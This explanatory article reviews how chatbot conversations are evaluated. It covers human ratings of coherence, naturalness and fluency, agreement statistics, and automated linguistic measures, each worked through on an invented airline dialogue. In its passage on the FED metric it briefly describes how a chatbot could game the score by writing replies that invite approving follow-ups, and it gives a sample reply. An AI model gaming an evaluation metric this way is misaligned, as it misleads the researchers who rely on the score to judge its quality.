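# Human Ratings and Automated Linguistic Analysis of Chatbot Conversations

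## What people rate and what a program measures

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language, usually by text. A task-oriented chatbot helps its user complete a specific task, such as booking a flight or arranging a repair. An open-domain chatbot converses on any topic and has no set task. A support or coaching chatbot also converses freely, but is meant to help its user with something, such as easing distress or keeping to an exercise plan. Liang and Li (2021), in *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, use the word "chatbot" only for programs without a task, while Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues, in their 2026 review *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, apply it to programs with one. Here the word covers all of these programs.

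*Quality Assessment Methods for Textual Conversational Interfaces* (Coppola and Ardito, 2021) traces the evaluation of chatbots to the early 1970s, when a team of psychiatrists put two early chatbots, Eliza and Parry, through Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell the program from a person. Evaluators now have two main options. They can ask people for a human rating, which is a score, choice or label for one message or a whole conversation. Or they can run a program over the transcript to get a linguistic measure, which is a number that a fixed procedure computes from the text, such as vocabulary variety or average sentence length.

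*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reviews 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025, about a quarter of them on dialogue. Around 95% of all the papers used an automatic score. The share with human ratings fell from 51% to 43% over the period, and in 2025 slightly more papers (46%) used a large language model as a judge.

### Coherence, naturalness and fluency

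A turn is one message by one speaker, and coherence is how well the turns of a conversation fit together without contradicting one another. Naturalness is how much a reply or conversation resembles what a person would say in that situation. Fluency is how grammatical and well formed the wording is, regardless of its content.

Suppose a traveller tells an airline's chatbot that the morning flight to Oslo is cancelled and asks whether they can still get there today. The reply "The museum opens at ten, and admission is free on Sundays" is fluent and grammatical but incoherent, because it has nothing to do with the question. "Affirmative. Conveyance to Oslo on the present date remains obtainable by means of the 16:40 departure" is coherent and grammatical, but no one at an airline desk talks like that. "Oh no, sorry! Theres still seats on the 4.40, want me grab you one?" has several errors but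 sounds like a helpful person typing in a hurry.

The three qualities overlap somewhat. A person at an airline desk would not start talking about museum hours, so the museum reply is unnatural as well as incoherent. Liang and Li recommend five criteria for rating chatbots and describe naturalness as the only one that requires an overall judgement across several aspects. A rater can judge fluency from the reply alone, but needs the earlier turns to judge coherence, and some idea of who is talking to whom and why to judge naturalness.

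Liang and Li distinguish local coherence, in which a reply connects with what came just before, from global coherence, in which the whole dialogue fits together. They treat freedom from contradiction separately and call it consistency. A chatbot that says it has never left Norway and later describes its childhood in Spain may be locally coherent at every turn while being inconsistent. *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) treats good ordering and linking of content as necessary for coherence but not sufficient. This matters for automated analysis because a program can easily count linking words such as "however" and "therefore" in a text that makes no sense.

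Naturalness and humanlikeness differ in a similar way. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) defines a text as humanlike if a human could have produced it, and as natural if a native speaker would be likely to use it in the given situation. The stiff Oslo reply could count as humanlike, since people write that way in legal notices, and still not be natural.

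Fluency is the hardest of the three to define. Howcroft and colleagues and Belz and colleagues both use it for text that flows well, and treat freedom from grammatical errors separately, as grammaticality. They also distinguish fluency from readability, the ease of reading that comes from common words and short sentences. A string of very short, repetitive sentences is readable but not fluent. Chatbot researchers have mostly used the word in a sense closer to the narrower definition given above, which ties fluency to grammar. Liang and Li summarize its meaning in chatbot research papers as the grammatical correctness of the replies.

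### One word, many questions

In practice, researchers have used these words so loosely that two results for "fluency" may describe quite different qualities. The fullest evidence comes from Howcroft and colleagues, who reviewed 165 papers with human evaluations, published between 2000 and 2019 in a specialist conference series on text generation. The papers contained 478 evaluations and used 204 names for the qualities they tested. The team then used the definitions and the questions put to raters to group evaluations that seemed to assess the same thing, and arrived at 71 distinct qualities. "Fluency" had 15 meanings, "coherence" eight and "naturalness" six. Some papers that reported fluency had in effect assessed humanlikeness, and at least one that reported coherence had assessed fluency and grammaticality.

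Those counts depend on judgement. The team tested its own consistency on ten papers. On a scale where 0 is the level of chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the five members who agreed best reached only 0.25 in deciding which quality an evaluation had assessed. They revised their instructions afterwards, so the final figures may be more consistent, but "15" is best read as "many". They disagreed partly because 279 of the 478 evaluations were reported without a definition of the quality, and 311 without the question put to the raters.

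Chatbot research shows the same pattern. Liang and Li collected 105 papers from 2016 to 2020. Raters judged fluency in 34 of them, coherence in 18 and naturalness in seven. By Liang and Li's reading, nearly half of the fluency ratings were about grammaticality or naturalness, and half of the coherence ratings were about relevance, consistency or keeping to the context. The wording of the rating criteria supports this. Luo and colleagues (2018) asked raters whether each sentence was grammatical. Liu and colleagues (2018) combined grammar with readability. See and colleagues (2019) asked, under the heading of fluency, "How naturally did this user speak English?" The hurried Oslo reply would score badly on grammar but rather well on naturalness.

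Belz, Mille and colleagues (2024) found that names and definitions still differed widely four years after the first warnings. A rater guideline in *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025), a set of test questions for language models, defines fluency as reading with ease and resembling natural human language, which merges it with naturalness. *Evaluate What You Can't Evaluate* (2023) uses a ten-level fluency scale whose lowest level includes poor coherence and whose eighth level includes natural expression, so a single number covers fluency, coherence and naturalness. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) compares several descriptions of fluency that differ in scope as well as length. The short one covers grammar and good writing, and the detailed one adds repetition and clarity of meaning. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), on rating explanations, drops the term. Its review of machine translation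 found that raters had almost never received a proper definition, and the definition it did find overlapped with two of its other criteria.

Papers are also often vague about what their automatic scores measure. Yang and colleagues checked 50 papers by hand and found that only 21% to 36% of mentions of an automatic score came with a statement of the quality it was meant to capture. They give a range because the two annotators did not always agree. In dialogue papers, researchers often report fluency ratings alongside BLEU, which measures how much a reply overlaps with one written in advance and does not directly test grammar.

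Yang and colleagues report that dialogue researchers still often rate coherence but rate fluency much less often than they did in 2020, probably because current models rarely make grammatical mistakes.

### How people record a judgement

The most familiar format is the Likert scale, a numbered scale that often runs from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. Strictly, the rater uses it to mark how much they agree with a statement such as "this reply sounds fluent", but many papers use the name for any numbered rating scale. In a pairwise choice, the rater sees two replies or two conversations and picks the better one. The rater doesn't have to decide what a "4" means, but the result doesn't show whether either option is good. A yes/no label is simpler still. The rater marks whether each turn, say, contradicts an earlier one, and the evaluator reports the share of turns marked "yes". Xu and colleagues (2021) did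 something similar with longer stretches of dialogue. They split each conversation by topic, gave each segment a 1 if its order was appropriate and a 0 if not, and averaged the results.

Raters most often score outputs one at a time. They did so in 207 of the 478 evaluations that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed. In 72 they compared or ranked several outputs, in 48 they rated their agreement with a statement, and in 38 they chose a category.

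A badly worded question can cause problems in any of these formats. Howcroft and colleagues found fifty prompts that referred to more than one quality, like "how grammatical and readable is this text?" One rater may give more weight to grammar and another to readability, and their scores will then differ even if they see the text the same way. Braggaar and colleagues point out that a single question can also miss much of a broad quality such as satisfaction, though asking several takes longer and costs more.

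What the rater sees also matters. Liang and Li describe three arrangements. In the most common, a worker reads a dialogue between two people and rates one machine-written reply to it. In another, chatbots talk to each other and a worker rates the logs. In the third, the worker chats with the program for several turns and rates the experience. Only this interactive arrangement produces a user rating, which comes from the person who held the conversation. The other two produce outside ratings, which come from someone who only read it. A rater who sees only one reply cannot tell whether the chatbot will contradict itself ten turns later, so a "coherence" score from the most common arrangement measures local coherence at best.

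### What agreement and correlation figures mean

Inter-annotator agreement is how closely independent raters agree on the same material. The plain percentage flatters them, because two people who guess will sometimes give the same answer. Kappa, a statistic for two raters who assign labels, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For a review by Braggaar and colleagues, two people screened the titles and abstracts of 64 papers and disagreed on whether to keep 13 of them. They agreed on 80% of the papers, but kappa was 0.491, which Braggaar and colleagues call moderate. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 60% agreement, as can easily happen when one of two answers is much more common than the other. Kappa was close to 0.5 because 80% is roughly halfway between 60% and perfect agreement.

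Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters and can treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. For both kappa and alpha, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level and a negative value is worse than chance. An intraclass correlation, which suits numerical scores, estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between conversations rather than from differences between raters or noise.

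Correlation instead measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposed) through 0 (no consistent relation) to 1 (exactly in step). Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's uses only their ranks. Suppose people rate five conversations 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for coherence, and a program counts 10, 12, 15, 20 and 90 linking words in them. Both sets put the conversations in the same order, so Spearman's correlation is 1, but the 90 lowers Pearson's to 0.78. Squaring Pearson's correlation shows how much of the variation in one set of scores a straight-line relation to the other explains, so a correlation of 0.4 corresponds to only 16%.

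Two sets of scores can correlate highly without agreeing. If one rater always scores one point lower than another, their scores correlate perfectly but never match. This makes correlation useful for comparing ratings with linguistic measures, since a 1-to-5 rating and a word count have no common unit.

### Three things called "objective"

Evaluators call ratings subjective and computed numbers objective. But "objective" has at least three uses in this field, and an argument about whether objective and subjective evaluation agree can go wrong if people mix them up.

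The term "objective evaluation" sometimes means a number computed from the text. This fits the definition given by Belz and colleagues, under which a method is objective if repeated measurements give the same result within some margin of precision. For example, counting the distinct words in a transcript gives the same result every time. However, the definition covers only repeatability. Braggaar and colleagues distinguish reliability, the consistency of a measurement, from validity, whether it captures what the researcher wants to know. They see automatic scores as generally more reliable and human ratings as more valid.

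People also call an outside reader objective, meaning impartial, because the reader was not part of the conversation and has no stake in it. But the reader is still giving an opinion, and a second reader may give a different one. *Report of the Study Group on Assessment and Evaluation*, a 1996 document on language technology, lists opinion scores, ratings and pairwise comparisons as subjective measures.

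The remaining use refers to a task outcome, such as whether the user got the booking and how long it took. Qu and Green (2002) gave eight users flight reservations to make, and the system logged the total time of each dialogue. Such figures are hard to dispute, but they depend on the user and the airline's database as well as on what the chatbot wrote. They can also differ from what users experience. Braggaar and colleagues cite work by Thompson and colleagues (1996) in which perceived waiting time predicted satisfaction better than actual waiting time did. Classification is inconsistent here too, as Howcroft and colleagues count task performance as a form of human evaluation.

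From here on, "objective" means a linguistic measure, and "subjective" means a human rating, whether from the user or an outside reader. Neither term is used for task outcomes.

These definitions imply that one end of a rating scale is better than the other, as a 5 for coherence is better than a 2, whereas many linguistic measures have no better end. Belz and colleagues class diversity, complexity, formality and length as features that a better system may produce more or less of, depending on its purpose. Braggaar and colleagues note that users of a task-oriented chatbot often want a quick exchange, while users of an open-domain one may expect a longer conversation. Twenty turns can therefore be a bad sign for a booking service and a good one for a companion chatbot.

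## How linguistic measures are computed from a dialogue

This short invented dialogue between a traveller and an airline's chatbot illustrates how most of these measures work. The traveller writes, "You have cancelled my flight to Oslo. Can I still get there today?" (turn 1). The chatbot replies, "I am sorry about the flight. The next flight to Oslo leaves at four, and it has seats" (turn 2). The traveller asks, "Does that flight have a meal?" (turn 3), and the chatbot answers, "Yes, the flight has a hot meal, and the meal is free" (turn 4). The traveller writes, "Great, please book me a seat" (turn 5), and the chatbot replies, "I have booked a seat for you. The seat is by the window" (turn 6).

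The chatbot's three turns have 18, 12 and 13 words (43 in total), and the traveller's three have 13, 6 and 6 (25 in total). The conversation is coherent, grammatical and reasonably natural, though a little plain. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations below use only the chatbot's words and ignore capitalization.

### Range of vocabulary

The simplest measure of vocabulary is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The chatbot uses 29 different words, so its ratio is 29 / 43 = 0.67.

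The ratio falls as a text gets longer. It is 16 / 18 = 0.89 after turn 2 and 22 / 30 = 0.73 after turn 4, before it reaches 0.67. Words such as "the" and "a" recur in any ordinary English text, so later sentences add fewer new words, even though the chatbot hasn't become more repetitive. This makes the ratio useless for comparing texts of very different lengths, which are common in chatbot research. *A Linguistic Comparison between Human and ChatGPT-Generated Conversations* (Sandler, Choung and colleagues, 2024) compared dialogues between people, which averaged 58 words, with dialogues between two copies of ChatGPT-3.5, a much older model than today's, which averaged 300. The human dialogues would have had the higher ratio even if people and ChatGPT drew on the same vocabulary.

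The ratio also depends on whether the evaluator pools the turns. The chatbot's separate turns have ratios of 0.89, 0.83 and 0.85, which average 0.86, but the same 43 words pooled into one text give 0.67. Researchers use both methods with other vocabulary measures. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) measured each chatbot turn separately and took the average, whereas *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) treated all the user messages as one text.

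The measure of textual lexical diversity, or MTLD, is designed to resist the effect of length. McCarthy and Jarvis's *MTLD, vocd-D, and HD-D* (2010) describes it as the average length of the stretches of text that keep up a set level of variety. The program reads from the first word and updates the type-token ratio as it goes. When the ratio drops below 0.72, the usual threshold, it counts one "factor" and starts again from the next word. For the chatbot's text this happens at the second "meal" in turn 4, the 28th word, where the ratio is 20 / 28 = 0.714. The remaining 15 words contain 12 different ones, a ratio of 0.80, so the threshold is not reached again. The program counts this remainder as part of a factor:

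partial factor = (1 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.72) = 0.71

The forward pass therefore gives 1.71 factors. The program then repeats the process from the last word to the first, which gives 1.81, and divides the number of words by the average of the two:

MTLD = 43 / 1.76 = 24.4

So the chatbot's wording stays varied for about 24 words at a time. Liu and colleagues found an MTLD of 59 for messages from real chatbot users, and 153 for messages that GPT-5.2 wrote when told to act as "a human user". The figure of 24 is unreliable because over 40% of the factors in each direction come from an unfinished stretch. Text length affects MTLD much less than it affects the simple ratio, but MTLD still needs more text than one short chat provides.

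Researchers mostly treat vocabulary range as a sign of naturalness. A low value can point to a chatbot that keeps reusing the same phrases, but a chatbot can also be far more varied than people are, as the figures for GPT-5.2 show. Neither measure accounts for meaning. If the chatbot had answered the question about the meal with five unrelated words, such as "aardvark, banjo, cardigan, dentist, elbow", its reply would have had the maximum type-token ratio of 1.

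### Readability and grammar

Readability formulas estimate how hard a text is from the length of its sentences and words. The best known is Flesch Reading Ease:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

The chatbot's 43 words form five sentences and have 47 syllables, so the score is 206.8 − 8.7 − 92.5 = 105.6. Higher scores mean easier text. A stiffer reply, "Conveyance to Oslo remains obtainable by means of the afternoon departure", has 11 words and 22 syllables and scores only 26.5. The formula can give scores outside the usually quoted range of 0 to 100, and often does for chat messages. Wang and colleagues limited their scores to between −100 and 120 before analysing them.

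The Flesch-Kincaid formula uses the same two ingredients to estimate the US school grade a reader would need:

0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

On this measure, the chatbot's turns score 0.7 and the stiff reply scores 12.3. A higher score means harder text, which is easy to get wrong when comparing studies.

Both formulas depend on punctuation, which chat users often leave out. Suppose the traveller had typed "hi my flight to oslo is cancelled can i still get there today please i have a meeting at six". A program would treat those 20 words as one sentence. Splitting them into three would lower the Flesch-Kincaid grade by about five, even though the words would be the same. Missing punctuation may partly explain why Liu and colleagues found a grade of 11.4 for real users, higher than for most of the simulated users they tested, who wrote tidier sentences.

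Evaluators sometimes use readability as evidence of fluency, but the formulas do not measure grammar or word order. "The seat is by the window" and "Window the by is seat the" both score 102.0.

A grammar checker is a more direct test of fluency. Liu and colleagues used a rule-based one, which compares a text with a list of known error patterns and counts the matches. Evaluators usually divide the count by the length of the text. A checker should find no errors in the six turns above. The hurried reply from the previous section ("Oh no, sorry! Theres still seats on the 4.40, want me grab you one?") has two errors in 14 words, a missing apostrophe and a missing "to". That is about 14 errors per hundred words. A stricter set of rules would also require "there are" before "seats", which would raise the rate to about 21.

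Liu and colleagues measured errors for a different reason. They wanted simulated users to behave like real ones, who make mistakes, so they treated an error rate close to the human one as a sign of naturalness. On their measure, real users had an error rate of 9.2, and most of the simulated users had rates of 2 to 3. GPT-5.2 acting as "a human user" came close to real users, at 9.9, but its vocabulary was far more varied than theirs.

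A checker finds only the patterns on its list, so it can pass badly written sentences. "The seat the flight the airline cancelled had was free" breaks no rule of English grammar, but most readers would need to read it several times to understand it.

### Word categories

Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, or LIWC, is a program that compares each word of a text with a set of word lists and reports the percentage of words that match each list. The current version has over 100 lists, some for grammatical categories such as articles and pronouns and others for psychological ones such as anger. In an example from LIWC's *How It Works*, a 1,000-word speech with 50 words on the positive emotion list scores 5.0% for positive emotion. A word can be on several lists. "Celebrate", for example, counts as both positive emotion and achievement.

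Eight of the chatbot's 43 words are articles ("the" or "a") and five are prepositions ("about", "to", "at", "for", "by"), so it scores 18.6% for articles and 11.6% for prepositions. The traveller uses two articles and one preposition in 25 words, which gives scores of 8% and 4%. These percentages are based on so few words that one more article would have raised the chatbot's article score by about two percentage points. LIWC advises scepticism about any text with fewer than 25 to 50 words, a range that covers both speakers here and many real chats.

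Researchers use LIWC to judge naturalness by comparing a chatbot's percentages with people's. Sandler and colleagues compared 19,533 human dialogues with the same number by ChatGPT and found that the averages differed significantly in 110 of 118 categories. LIWC also combines some categories into summary scores. One of these, "clout", is higher for speakers who often say "you" and "we" and rarely say "I". ChatGPT averaged 65 on it, and people averaged 35. The human dialogues also varied more from one to the next in most of the categories reported. Sandler and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's lower variation to its settings and training, but length probably contributed too, because a percentage based on 58 words varies more by chance than one based on 300.

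LIWC counts words without regard to their sense. "You will be mad about the window seat" is cheerful, but LIWC counts "mad" as an anger word. LIWC's developers acknowledge this problem and argue that such errors matter little in longer texts, where a happy writer will use many other positive words. But a chatbot's reply may be only eight words long, which leaves few other words to offset an error.

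### Predictability

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. Perplexity summarizes how well the model predicted the words that actually came. To calculate it, multiply the probabilities of all the words, take the root that corresponds to the number of words, and turn the result upside down:

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Suppose that a model gives the six words of "The seat is by the window" probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.05, 0.8 and 0.25. Their product is 0.0001, its sixth root is 0.215, and the perplexity is 4.6. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 4.6 equally likely words each time. (Real models often split words into smaller pieces, but the arithmetic is the same.)

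Evaluators usually take low perplexity as a sign of fluency, since models tend to give ungrammatical wording a low probability. If the model also receives the earlier turns, it should give irrelevant replies a low probability too, so evaluators can also treat low perplexity as a sign of coherence. But a good reply can also have high perplexity. If the seat had been "by the wing" and the model had given "wing" a probability of 0.0025, the perplexity would have risen from 4.6 to 10, although the new sentence is just as grammatical and fits the conversation just as well.

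Repetition causes the reverse mistake. "I am sorry about the flight about the flight about the flight about the flight" is badly formed, but after the second repetition a model can predict what follows almost perfectly, so each further "about the flight" improves the average.

Perplexity also depends on the model used to compute it. A model trained on internet forums will give forum language a low perplexity and may give the phrasing of an airline desk a higher one. Perplexities from different models are therefore not comparable, particularly if the models split words differently.

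Another approach is to look at what a person would be likely to say next. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) introduced FED (fine-grained evaluation of dialog), a measure based on the idea that a user who replies "That's not very interesting" has in effect rated the chatbot's turn. Users seldom give such clear feedback, so FED uses a language model in place of the user. The model, DialoGPT, was trained on 147 million conversation-like exchanges from Reddit. FED uses it only to calculate how likely it would be to write certain follow-ups that Mehri and Eskenazi chose in advance.

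There is a separate set of follow-ups for each of 18 qualities, among them fluency, coherence and consistency, with up to four positive follow-ups and one to four negative ones. The score for a quality is

(sum of log-likelihoods of positive follow-ups) − (sum of log-likelihoods of negative follow-ups)

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model would write that sentence. It is always negative because the probability is less than 1. For example, with one complaint, "You are so confusing", and no positive follow-up, the complaint's log-likelihood might be −16 after the chatbot's answer about the meal and −12 after an answer about museum opening hours. A difference of 4 means the complaint is about 55 times as likely after the museum answer. The score subtracts these negative numbers, so it is 16 for the good answer and 12 for the bad one.

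Both numbers are informative only for comparing replies or systems scored with the same list of follow-ups. A quality with only negative follow-ups always gets a positive score, however bad the reply, and adding another negative follow-up to the list raises every score.

Mehri and Eskenazi expected complaints to be more useful than praise, because people might write "That's not relevant" after an irrelevant reply but rarely praise a reply for being relevant. Similarly, they thought FED would measure consistency poorly, because people on a forum with many participants rarely point out that someone has contradicted an earlier message.

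*Open-Domain Dialog Evaluation using Follow-Ups Likelihood* (De Bruyn, Lotfi and colleagues, 2022) presents FULL, a simpler version of FED. It uses a different conversational model and only five follow-ups, all of them complaints. Two are "You're really confusing" and "What are you trying to say?", and the other three are accusations that the chatbot is irrelevant, boring or uninterested. FULL measures only how likely these follow-ups are given the conversation, whereas FED also included the likelihood of the conversation itself, which skewed its scores towards the kind of text found on Reddit. FULL also has no separate scores for separate qualities, because De Bruyn and colleagues found that follow-ups meant for one quality often correlated more closely with human ratings of an unrelated one. A FED score labelled "coherent" may therefore depend a good deal on other qualities.

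Mehri and Eskenazi acknowledge that a chatbot could game FED by writing replies that invite follow-ups that raise its score. For example, the reply "There is a meal. Isn't that amazing? Say wow!" would probably make the follow-up "Wow! Very interesting" more likely, which would raise the score without improving the reply.

### Links between turns

The measures of wording above would give the same result if someone shuffled the sentences of the dialogue, apart from small changes in MTLD. Coherence depends on order, so measuring it requires some record of how each turn connects with the others. The entity grid, which Barzilay and Lapata (2008), in *Modeling Local Coherence*, developed for written texts, keeps track of which things come up where. Each row is a sentence and each column a thing mentioned. A cell shows whether the thing is the subject of the sentence (S), its object (O), present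 in some other role (X) or absent (–). If it has several roles, the highest counts, with S above O and O above X. Cervone, Stepanov and Riccardi (2018), in *Coherence Models for Dialogue*, used turns for the rows instead. On that plan, the Oslo dialogue looks like this:

| Turn | flight | Oslo | seat | meal | window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O | X | – | – | – |
| 2 | S | X | O | – | – |
| 3 | S | – | – | O | – |
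| 4 | S | – | – | S | – |
| 5 | – | – | O | – | – |
| 6 | – | – | S | – | X |

The columns show the conversation moving from the flight to the meal and then to the seat. But the grid wrongly has one column for two different flights, the cancelled one in turn 1 and the four o'clock one in turn 2, because the program matches nouns. Barzilay and Lapata wanted one column for each thing rather than each word, so that "Microsoft" and "the company" would share a column. To do this, the program must work out which expressions refer to the same thing, and it will sometimes get that wrong.

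To turn the grid into numbers, the program counts how the entries in each column change from one row to the next. Five columns with five steps each make 25 transitions. Three of them go from object to subject (O S), as when the traveller asks for a meal and the meal is the subject of the chatbot's reply, so this transition has a probability of 3 / 25 = 0.12. Two are S S (0.08), and eleven go from absent to absent (0.44). Each cell has four possible entries, so there are 16 possible transitions from one row to the next, and the dialogue becomes a list of 16 probabilities. Longer transitions can also be counted, but *Coherence Modeling of Asynchronous Conversations* (2018) notes that transitions over k sentences need 4ᵏ numbers, so the list grows quickly.

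Barzilay and Lapata turned this list into a coherence score by training a program to tell original texts from copies whose sentences were in random order. The program then ranked new texts by how closely their transitions resembled those of the originals. A coherence score from a grid therefore depends on the training texts as well as on the dialogue.

*Is this Dialogue Coherent?* (Cervone and Riccardi, 2020) lists several weaknesses of the grid. Most of it is usually empty, since something mentioned only once, like the window, still needs its own column. The method treats the columns as independent. The transition probabilities also do not record which word was in which column, so swapping "meal" and "Oslo" throughout the dialogue would leave them unchanged.

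The grid's most serious weakness is that it doesn't detect when a reply mentions the right things but makes no sense. Cervone, Stepanov and Riccardi give the example of a speaker who answers "Do you have dogs?" by asking about the average height of dogs. If the chatbot in the Oslo dialogue had answered the question about the meal with the self-contradictory "The flight has no meal, and the meal is free", that reply's row in the grid would have been identical to that of the real turn 4.

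Cervone and colleagues therefore added dialogue acts, which are labels for what a turn does, such as asking a yes/no question or giving an opinion. They tested several versions on telephone conversations by measuring how often each one distinguished the original from a copy with its turns shuffled, where guessing would be right half the time. The grid with grammatical roles was right 65% of the time, and a simpler grid that recorded only whether each thing was present was right 71% of the time. The sequence of dialogue acts, with no information about the things mentioned, was right 99.8% of the time. The test is easy because shuffling separates questions from their answers, but the results still suggest that grammatical roles matter less in conversation than in the news articles for which the grid was first used.

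Sentence embeddings offer a way to compare turns that share a meaning but not their words. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a language model produces for a sentence. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. To compare two of them, evaluators usually calculate the cosine similarity. They multiply the lists number by number, add up the results, and divide by the product of the two lists' lengths (the square root of the sum of each list's squared numbers):

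cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

To keep the numbers small, suppose turn 3 has the embedding (2, 1, 2) and turn 4 has (2, 2, 1). Then a · b = 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, each embedding has length √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3, and the similarity is 8 / (3 × 3) = 0.89. If the museum answer had the embedding (1, 2, −2), its similarity to turn 3 would be 0. Evaluators take high similarity between neighbouring turns as a sign of coherence, and they average it over all neighbouring pairs to score the dialogue.

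A chatbot can get a perfect score of 1 by repeating the traveller's question word for word. A bare "Yes" may be a perfectly good answer, but it would probably score much lower than turn 4 because it says almost nothing about flights or meals. Embeddings are also rather insensitive to negation, so "The flight has no meal" may score nearly as high as "The flight has a meal".

Similarity between two of the user's turns can also be a bad sign. Wang and colleagues looked for users who had to repeat a request, which suggests that the chatbot's answer had not helped. Their program removes common words from each message and compares the remaining words in several ways. One is the Jaccard similarity, the number of shared words divided by the number of different words across both messages. Another is containment, the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the shorter message. The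 program multiplies containment by 0.85, takes the highest of its scores, and marks a message as a repetition if that score is at least 0.72. If a traveller writes "Book a seat" and later "Book a window seat", the messages share two of three words once "a" is removed, so the Jaccard similarity is only 0.67. But the later message contains every word of the earlier one, so containment is 1 and the final score is at least 0.85. The program would therefore mark the later message as a repetition, even though the traveller was asking for something more specific.

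### Similarity between speakers

People who talk to each other often start to sound alike, and some researchers treat this as a sign of a natural conversation. Language style matching measures it with function words, the small grammatical words such as articles and prepositions, which depend less on the topic than nouns do. For each category, as LIWC's *Understanding and Using LSM* explains, the program compares how much of each speaker's text falls into it. With p₁ and p₂ as the two percentages, the formula is

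1 − |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂ + 0.0001)

Articles make up 18.6% of the chatbot's words and 8% of the traveller's. The score for articles is 1 minus the difference between these percentages divided by their sum, or 1 − 10.6 / 26.6 = 0.60. Prepositions, at 11.6% and 4%, score 0.51. The full measure averages the scores for nine categories, giving a result between 0 and 1. Example code from Texas Tech University lists the other seven categories: personal pronouns, impersonal pronouns, adverbs, conjunctions, auxiliary verbs, negations and quantifiers. Language Log's *Little words* (2011) describes the measure's use on speed dates, with one score per date.

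The 0.0001 prevents division by zero when neither speaker uses a category, but it can produce odd scores in short chats. The traveller and the chatbot use no negations, so they score a perfect 1 for negations. If the traveller had written "not" once, the score would have been almost 0.

Style matching also ignores who adapted to whom. Bhatt and Rios (2021), in *Detecting Bot-Generated Text by Characterizing Linguistic Accommodation in Human-Bot Interactions*, used a measure that takes the order of turns into account. It asks how much more likely a speaker is to use a category of words when the other speaker has just used it:

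accommodation = P(category in reply, given that it was in the previous turn) − P(category in reply)

For example, the traveller uses first-person singular words, such as "I", "me" and "my", in turns 1 and 5. The chatbot uses "I" in both of the replies that follow, so the first probability is 2 / 2 = 1. It uses such words in two of its three replies overall, so the second is 0.67, and accommodation is 0.33. A positive score can indicate that a chatbot is adapting to its user, but a simpler explanation here is that it said "I" once to apologize and once to confirm the booking. Three replies are far too few for this calculation, but the effect of the topic can also be mistaken for adaptation in longer chats, whenever it leads both speakers to use the same kinds of words. Bhatt and Rios also note that the method assumes messages of similar length. A long message is likely to contain almost every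 category, whatever the other speaker has just written.

*Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) bases its main comparison of chatbot and user on the cosine between embeddings designed to represent style rather than topic, instead of on word lists. It also compares the average length of their messages, which in the Oslo dialogue would be 14.3 words for the chatbot and 8.3 for the traveller, a difference of six. Finally, it counts the positive words the two have in common.

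A chatbot that repeated every message it received would score well on all of these measures because its style would match the user's perfectly, but no one would find the conversation natural.

### Overlap with a reference reply

Reference-based metrics compare a chatbot's reply with one that a person wrote in advance for the same point in the conversation. They originated in fields such as machine translation and summarization. At turn 4, for example, a metric might compare the chatbot's reply, "Yes, the flight has a hot meal, and the meal is free", with the reference, "There is a free meal on the flight".

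Word-overlap F1 ignores word order. Six words match: "is", "a", "free", "meal", "the" and "flight". "Meal" and "the" each occur twice in the chatbot's reply but once in the reference, so they count once. Precision is the share of the reply's words that match, 6 / 12 = 0.50, and recall is the share of the reference's words that the reply covers, 6 / 8 = 0.75. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.60

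ROUGE is a family of scores that traditionally emphasize recall. ROUGE-1 counts single words and gives the same 0.75. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. The reference has seven pairs, and only "the flight" appears in the reply, so the score is 1 / 7 = 0.14. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occur in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. Here that series is "a … meal … the", which contains three of the reference's eight words, so the score is 3 / 8 = 0.38.

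BLEU is based on precision. It calculates the share of the reply's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that appear in the reference, and combines the four shares:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty lowers the score of a reply that is shorter than the reference, because otherwise a chatbot could get perfect precision with one word that is likely to be in the reference. The chatbot's reply is longer than the reference, so there is no penalty. Its shares for single words and pairs are 6 / 12 and 1 / 11. It has no triple in common with the reference, so p₃ and the whole score are 0. If BLEU stops at pairs, the reply scores 0.21. Evaluators usually pool the counts over many replies or add a small amount to each count, so that one zero does not make the whole score 0.

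Compare this with a reply that would mislead the traveller, "There is no free meal on the flight":

| Score | The chatbot's reply | "There is no free meal on the flight" |
|---|---|---|
| Word-overlap F1 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| ROUGE-2 recall | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| BLEU, up to pairs | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| BLEU, up to runs of four | 0 | 0.59 |

The false reply scores higher on every measure because it differs from the reference by only one word, while the true reply is phrased differently. Researchers have used overlap scores as evidence of fluency, coherence and general quality. The scores measure how closely a reply resembles one person's reply. This is closest to measuring naturalness, but only if people would all have said much the same thing.

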